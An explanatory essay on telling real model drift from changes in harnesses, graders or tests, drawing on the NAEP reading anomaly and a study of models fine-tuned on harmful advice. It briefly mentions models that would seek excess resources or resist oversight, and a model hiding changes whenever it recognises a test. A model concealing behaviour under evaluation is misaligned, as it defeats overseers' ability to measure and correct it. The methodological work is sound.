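Education researchers faced this problem before anyone tested language models. When a school adopts a new reading course and its pupils score higher the next year, the course may not be the cause. In 1963 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Julian Stanley published a list of other possible causes, and several apply to AI models. "History" is any other event between the two measurements, such as a provider replacing its servers. "Instrumentation" is a change in the test or its marking. "Testing" is the effect of having seen the test before, which for a model means contamination. "Regression" is the tendency of extreme scores to be followed by more ordinary ones, so a user who starts tracking a service after an unusually bad day will probably record an improvement even if nothing has changed.

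A trend supports a claim about the model only as far as these rival explanations predict something different. Bayes' rule puts this exactly:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the model changed / chance of the evidence if the rival is true)

Suppose a score rises by 6 points in the week that a team installs a new harness, and the team thinks the model and the harness are equally likely causes. Either would produce the rise, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay even, however small the error bars are. The team then runs an old model, whose weights it knows haven't changed, through both harnesses, and the score doesn't move. If an unchanged score is 90% likely when the harness didn't cause the rise and 10% likely when it did, the odds become 9 to 1 in favour of the model. The second test is informative because the two explanations predict different results. William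 Shadish, Thomas Cook and Donald Campbell recommend adding comparisons of this kind in their 2002 textbook.

### Control series and known dates

A control series is a second series of scores from the same test at the same times, on something that the claimed cause could not have affected. Suppose a commercial service falls from 60 to 54 in a month, while an open model that the team runs from its own saved weights falls from 50 to 46. The change in the service beyond the change in the control is

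(54 − 60) − (46 − 50) = −2

Something, perhaps a stricter grader, lowered the control's score by 4 points and probably lowered the service's score by about as much. Subtracting the control's fall from the service's 6-point fall leaves 2 points, but it also adds the control's noise. With 1,000 fresh questions in every run, the standard error rises from 2.2 points for the service's fall to 3.1 for the difference. The 6-point fall was 2.7 standard errors from zero, but the remaining 2 points could easily be due to chance. Giving both models the same questions every month would reduce both standard errors.

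Different controls can expose different rival explanations. An open model on the team's own machines shares the harness, the questions and the grader with the service, but not the provider's servers. Another model from the same provider may share the servers, but the provider could change that model too. A set of saved answers that the team regrades every month controls only for the grader. None of these works if the control scores close to 0% or 100%, because its score has little room to move.

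Sometimes the team knows when a suspected cause began. It can then use an interrupted time series, which compares many scores before the date with many after it:

score = a + bt + cD + dD(t − T)

T is the date of the change, and D is 0 before that date and 1 from then on. The slope before the change is b, the jump at the change is c, and d is the later slope minus the earlier one. For example, suppose weekly scores are 60, 61, 62 and 63 before a new system prompt, and 67, 68, 69 and 70 after it. The last four scores average 7 points more than the first four, but the earlier rise of 1 point a week would have produced 4 of those points without the new prompt. The fit gives a jump of 3 points and no change in slope.

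The date of a change has to come from a change log or an announcement. If the analyst picks it from the scores, the jump will look larger than it is, as happens when a breakpoint is picked that way. Even when the date comes from a log, something else that happened that week could explain the jump. A change that someone later reverses gives better evidence. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort on 4 March and restored it on 7 April. If a series fell on the first date and recovered on the second, it would be hard to explain by a gradual change in the weights, or by anything else that did not start and stop on the same days.

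### The 1986 reading anomaly

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of American pupils aged 9, 13 and 17, and its reading trend goes back to 1971. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) reports that reading scores dropped substantially at ages 9 and 17 between 1984 and 1986 and rose slightly at 13. NAEP's director, Archie Lapointe, found the falls unbelievable and argued that everyone would have noticed a real decline of that size.

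Lapointe also had several control series. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reported that scores in the other subjects looked normal, and that test publishers and state officials had seen no similar fall in reading on their own tests. This suggested a fault in the test but did not locate it. NAEP's staff checked the sampling, the statistics, the types of question, and even whether the space shuttle Challenger's explosion on a testing day had upset the pupils. None of these explained the fall, and NAEP held back the results.

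A panel of 15 experts appointed by the US Education Department blamed the design and administration of the test, Rothman reported in *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (1988). Pupils had taken the 1986 test 22 days earlier in the year than the 1984 one, and had to answer more questions about their backgrounds. The gap between strong and weak readers had widened, and the panel thought the changes to the test might have hurt weaker pupils most. It also suspected that the 1984 scores were unusually high, because stricter graduation rules may have led more weak 17-year-olds to drop out before the test.

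One member, the Harvard reading specialist Jeanne Chall, dissented. She argued that the decline was real and came from changes in teaching, such as the move away from phonics (teaching children to sound out words) in the early grades, which could have harmed weak readers aged 9. The panel's chairman, Edward Haertel, replied that curricula do not change that fast, which is a good objection because scores fell sharply in two years. The move away from phonics also can't explain a sudden fall among 17-year-olds, who had left the early grades about a decade before. But weak readers would have scored lower in 1986 under either Chall's explanation or the panel's, so the wider gap could not show which was right.

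A bridge study can show how much of a change in scores came from the test rather than the pupils. Researchers give an old and a new version of the test in the same year to two groups randomly selected from the same population, so the groups read equally well on average. If their scores differ by more than chance would explain, the versions must differ in difficulty. In 1988 NAEP ran such a study with its 1984 and 1986 tests. Subtracting the gap between the versions from the fall in scores between 1984 and 1986 gives an estimate of the change in the pupils, if the gap was the same in 1986 as in 1988.

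The results appeared in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990). According to Rothman's summary in *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (1990), most of the fall probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context. Reading had still declined slightly at all three ages, but was back at its 1984 level by 1988. The report called these results "not fully understood", and NAEP again left 1986 out of its published trend. Later accounts are less tentative. Kolen, in *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP*, attributes the decline to changes in procedure, not to any actual change in reading.

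The 13-year-olds' published scores had risen slightly, which helped convince NAEP that something was wrong with the test. After the bridge adjustment, their scores also showed a slight decline. If both reports are right, the changes to the test lowered scores at ages 9 and 17 and raised them a little at 13. The control series correctly pointed to a problem with the test, but it was not a clean measure of what would have happened without the changes.

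The report's best-known recommendation was "When measuring change, do not change the measure." It also advised NAEP to use a new question to measure trends only after it had appeared in two consecutive assessments.

### Bridge runs for models

Testing a model on two versions of a test is easier than testing pupils. A pupil who has taken one version may do better on the other because of the practice, which is why NAEP needs two groups. A model with fixed weights keeps nothing from one run to the next unless its harness stores it, so the same model can take both versions. A bridge run does this by putting an old model through the new set-up, or a new model through the old one. Suppose a team replaces its model and its set-up at the same time, and then makes both bridge runs:

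| | Old set-up | New set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60 | 66 |
| New model | 62 | 70 |

Without the bridge runs, the team would have plotted 60 and then 70, a rise of 10 points. On the old set-up, the new model is only 2 points better than the old one. On the new set-up, it is 4 points better. The model's contribution therefore depends on the set-up, which is an interaction of the kind that also occurs with prompts. Its size is

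(70 − 66) − (62 − 60) = 2

The 10 points consist of 2 for the new model on the old set-up, 6 for the old model on the new set-up, and 2 that appear only when the team uses both. The four scores don't show whether those last 2 points are due to the model or the set-up. Perhaps the new set-up offers a tool that only the new model can use well. A company choosing a model for the new set-up should use the 4-point gain measured there, while someone extending a series of scores from the old set-up should use the 2-point gain. Reporting both gains is better than averaging them to 3, because the new model didn't gain 3 points on either set-up.

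A team that can do only one bridge run has to assume no interaction, meaning that the new set-up changes both models' scores by the same amount. If it runs the old model on the new set-up and the score rises by 6 points, it subtracts 6 from the new model's 70 and plots 64 in the old series. The new model would have scored 62 on the old set-up, so the plot shows a rise of 4 points instead of 2.

Interactions are also hard to measure, because the noise in all four scores affects the result. With fresh questions for every run, a 2-point interaction would need about 8,700 questions per run to reach significance. Reusing the same questions would cut that to about 4,400 if pairing halves the variance, as it typically does. Most teams will therefore be unable to rule out an interaction of a few points.

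METR ran five models on both its old and new software. It tested each model for a difference between the platforms, but did not test whether that difference varied between models. It also compared the platforms task by task, which can show whether a few tasks are responsible for a difference. Success rates were higher on the old platform for 51 tasks and on the new one for 31. Only 3 of the differences were significant, and METR found no pattern among the tasks that differed most. It attributes the imbalance to GPT-4o and o3, the two models that did better on the old platform overall.

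NAEP used a bridge to update its whole trend test in 2004. According to NAEP's *Comparison of Bridge and Modified Assessments*, the modified test replaced outdated reading passages, moved the background questions to the end and removed "I don't know" as an option in mathematics. It also made special arrangements so that more pupils with disabilities or limited English could take part. Researchers randomly assigned pupils to the modified test or to one that repeated the old questions and procedures. At age 9, the average reading score was 219 on the old test and 216 on the modified one. At ages 13 and 17, the 2-point gaps were not significant.

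NAEP's figures do not support so broad a conclusion as its claim that its many changes made little difference to scores, because analysts had already removed most of any difference. They left out the pupils who had special arrangements, set the two averages equal, and then put those pupils back. The remaining gaps mainly reflect who took the modified test and are little evidence of whether the new questions were harder.

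Even with the averages set equal, the study could still check whether the change affected some groups more than others. Boys aged 9 scored 4 points lower on the modified test in both reading and mathematics, and both gaps were significant. For girls, the gap was 2 points in reading and zero in mathematics, and neither result was significant. This is weak evidence that the change affected boys more, because a significant result for one group and a non-significant one for another do not establish that the groups differ. With so many groups to compare, a few significant gaps are also likely by chance.

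### Testing the test

Control series and bridge runs separate a change in the model from a change in its surroundings. Other safeguards check whether the test can measure change at all, and whether the analyst has read too much into it:

| Safeguard | What the team does | Error it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Null test | Compares two runs of an unchanged model | Error bars that are too narrow |
| Positive control | Makes a known change and tries to measure it | A test that cannot register a real change |
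| Several prompts | Asks each question in different wordings | A result that depends on one wording |
| Fresh questions | Repeats the comparison on new questions | Memorised answers, and effects that looked large by luck |
| Rules fixed in advance | Chooses the measure, the threshold and the number of runs before seeing any scores | Picking whatever turns out significant |
| Equivalence bound | States how large a change the data still allow | Taking "no change detected" to mean "no change" |

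Kaplan used all of these in the October 2026 study of small open models fine-tuned on medical advice, though not always in advance. The main set has 30 questions about self-interest, such as whether the model would take more resources or access than its task needs. A larger open model wrote six wordings of each question, 180 prompts in total, and also classified the replies. Kaplan counts the 30 questions, not the 180 prompts, as independent. Treating every wording as separate evidence would have understated the variance of some comparisons by a factor of up to three.

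For the null test, every version of the models answered all the prompts twice. Across 40 versions, the two self-interest scores typically differed by about 3 points, but in both directions, so the average difference was only 0.6. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero for 2 of the 40 versions. It also excluded zero for 1 version on the questions about accepting human oversight, and for none on the questions about refusing harmful requests. That makes 3 false alarms in 120 comparisons, where 6 would be expected, so the intervals were not too narrow.

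A null test captures only the variation caused by conditions that differ between its two runs. When Kaplan measured the unmodified model on different server instances, the scores varied by up to about 3 points, and the intervals do not account for this variation. A team that tracks a service for months should therefore spread its null runs over different days and machines.

The positive control was a model fine-tuned only on harmful advice. With reasoning switched on, 84.5% of its answers to the self-interest questions were acceptable, compared with 96.6% for a model fine-tuned only on correct advice, a difference of 12 points (interval 8 to 17). Kaplan compared it with the correct-advice model because any fine-tuning can change behaviour. In one of the two models, training on correct advice alone lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests by 19 points. If Kaplan had used the unmodified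 model as the baseline, that drop would also have looked like an effect of the harmful advice.

Kaplan also varied the share of harmful advice. With reasoning switched off, self-interest scores fell by about 5 points when a quarter of the advice was harmful, 15 when half was, 30 when three-quarters was and 43 when all of it was harmful. A graded response like this is stronger evidence of change than a single fall. A server fault or chance could lower one score, but neither is likely to make scores fall further each time the harmful share rises.

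An earlier trial on seven kinds of behaviour had found no clear change in the overall score, but a fall of about 18 points in self-interest. Anyone who picks the largest of several noisy effects will probably overestimate it, so Kaplan wrote new questions before measuring self-interest again. The fall on the new questions was 12 points. The earlier trial's interval ran from about 7 to 30 points, so the two estimates are compatible.

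### What a test can miss

A team that finds no change should say how large a change it would have found. Kaplan defines the smallest detectable drift as the change that a test would detect 80% of the time at the usual 5% threshold:

smallest detectable drift = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error

The 0.84 raises the chance of passing the 1.96 threshold from 50% to 80%. These are some of Kaplan's values, in percentage points, from comparisons that found little or no drift:

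| Model tested | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on, 75% harmful advice | 3.2 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off, 25% harmful advice | 8.0 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Llama, correct advice only | 10.8 | 11.3 | 19.6 |

The same 30 self-interest questions can detect a 3-point change in Qwen with reasoning on, but a change in Llama has to reach 11 points to be detected. Qwen gives the acceptable answer about 95% of the time, so its answers vary little, while Llama gives it about 63% of the time. However, Qwen's high score leaves almost no room to measure an improvement. The set on harmful requests is the least sensitive. It has 35 questions with one wording each, and could easily miss a 10-point change.

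Halving the smallest detectable drift takes four times as many questions. Detecting a drift of 5 points in the noisier models would take 50 to 140 questions. A better classifier would help much less. When Kaplan had 600 replies classified a second time, 98.5% of the labels stayed the same, and the classifier accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability in the comparisons. Most of the rest came from the models giving different answers to the same prompt.

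After the measurement, an equivalence bound gives the range of changes that the data still allow. It is the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval:

bound = |measured change| + 1.645 × standard error

The analyst has to rule out a large rise and a large fall separately, so a 90% interval, which leaves 5% on each side, matches the usual threshold. With three-quarters harmful advice and reasoning on, the self-interest score fell by 1.2 points. The smallest detectable drift was 3.2 points, which implies a standard error of 1.1, so the analyst can rule out a change of more than about 3 points in either direction. This is useful to anyone who can tolerate a change of 3 points. For harmful requests, the standard error in the same comparison was over 5 points, so even a measured change of zero would have left a fall of 8 points possible.

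The bound applies only to the configuration the team tested. With reasoning off, the same weights scored 30 points lower than the correct-advice model. Kaplan also calculated the bounds after seeing the results, and had not formally set 5 points beforehand as the largest change that would count as "no effect". An analyst who sets this margin afterwards can always choose one that the result satisfies. Kaplan did fix each experiment's main comparison and analysis before running it, and labelled later additions as exploratory.

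A team should also decide in advance when to stop collecting data. If it keeps adding questions until the result is significant, it will eventually get a significant result even if the model has not changed.

Checks of this kind would not reveal a change that a model hides whenever it recognises a test. Two AI judges gave Kaplan's prompts an average of 6 out of 7 for how much they looked like tests. Drift was no higher or lower on the more test-like questions, which is reassuring about accidental drift, but Kaplan did not study deliberate concealment.

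Users of a closed service can't fine-tune its weights to create a positive control, but they can make known changes to the answers it returns. Suppose the service scores 60% and a weaker model scores 40% on the same questions. If users replace a random fifth of the service's answers with the weaker model's, the score should fall by 4 points. A tracker that fails to detect this drop would also fail to detect it if the provider sent a fifth of requests to the weaker model.

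### Retired models and ageing tests

A bridge run needs both set-ups and at least one model that can run on both. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models on its new tasks, partly because providers had withdrawn some of the others. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the harness. METR left out other models because they had been far behind the best of their time and would hardly have affected the trend. It ran the March version of GPT-4 and o1-preview on the new tasks before they became unavailable, but only on the old software. The new series therefore mixes two platforms, though the three models that METR ran on both with the new tasks got nearly the same results on each.

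Outsiders usually can't make a bridge run after a provider has replaced a model without notice, because only the provider has the old weights. For a planned change, it is safest to make the bridge run while the old model is still available, before anyone has a reason to doubt the trend.

Bridges also cost money. In 2004, NAEP tested about 28,000 pupils under the old procedures and another 46,000 under the new ones. A team that replaces a model and a set-up together has to pay for four runs instead of two. Budget problems can delay even a well-established series. Haertel, who had chaired the 1988 panel, reported in *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments* (2016) that NAEP had postponed its next trend tests from 2016 to 2020 and then to 2024, mainly for lack of money.

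Keeping the same test avoids the need for bridges between tests, but what a test measures can change even when its wording doesn't. Kolen gives the example of a question about acid rain that NAEP asked in 1978, 1982, 1986 and 1988. The question became easier over those years, presumably because acid rain was in the news and not because pupils had learned more science. Contamination has the same effect on a public test for AI models, since a question that models once had to solve may later require only memory.

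NAEP kept many of its questions secret to protect them. According to Haertel, it published roughly half of its early mathematics and reading questions after the first assessments and never reused those. This let the public see what the tests involved, but it left fewer questions that could link one assessment to the next. AI developers face the same choice between publishing tasks so that others can inspect them and keeping tasks private so that models can't train on them.

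A secret test can still become outdated. NAEP's early mathematics objectives for 17-year-olds included using a slide rule. A test that kept such questions would measure trends in a skill that schools no longer teach. NAEP dropped its long-term science trend from the 2004 assessment because the content was seriously out of date and nobody knew how to write comparable replacements. Tests for AI models become outdated faster, because the newest models solve nearly every task in a fixed set within a few years. Scores then have little room to rise, even if the models keep improving.

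Researchers can't measure change unless they hold the measure constant, but what students learn keeps changing, so a constant measure gradually stops measuring it. Ho, an education researcher at Harvard, calls this an apparent paradox. *NAEP Framework and Trend Considerations* (2022) recommends small, continual revisions instead of occasional large ones. Kolen favours two designs. In one, a single test changes over time, and the old and new versions overlap at every change. In the other, a separate trend test changes only slightly, while the main test can change with the curriculum.

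Each overlap adds its own error. If every bridge has an independent standard error of s points, a comparison across k bridges has an error of at least

s√k

If each bridge has an error of 1 point, a comparison across nine revisions has an error of 3 points, before counting the noise in the scores. Interactions between the harness and the model can also add a bias that does not average out. If every new harness suits newer models slightly better, each bridge that uses only the older model will make that advantage look like improvement in the newer one.

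Running two tests avoids some of this, but it costs more and the tests may disagree. NAEP has run both a main test and a long-term trend test for decades, and Haertel notes that their trend lines do not quite match over the years they share. The main test found larger relative gains in writing among high-school pupils than the trend test did. Kolen lists differences in content, question format and which pupils took part, and says it is hard to tell exactly how each affects the results.
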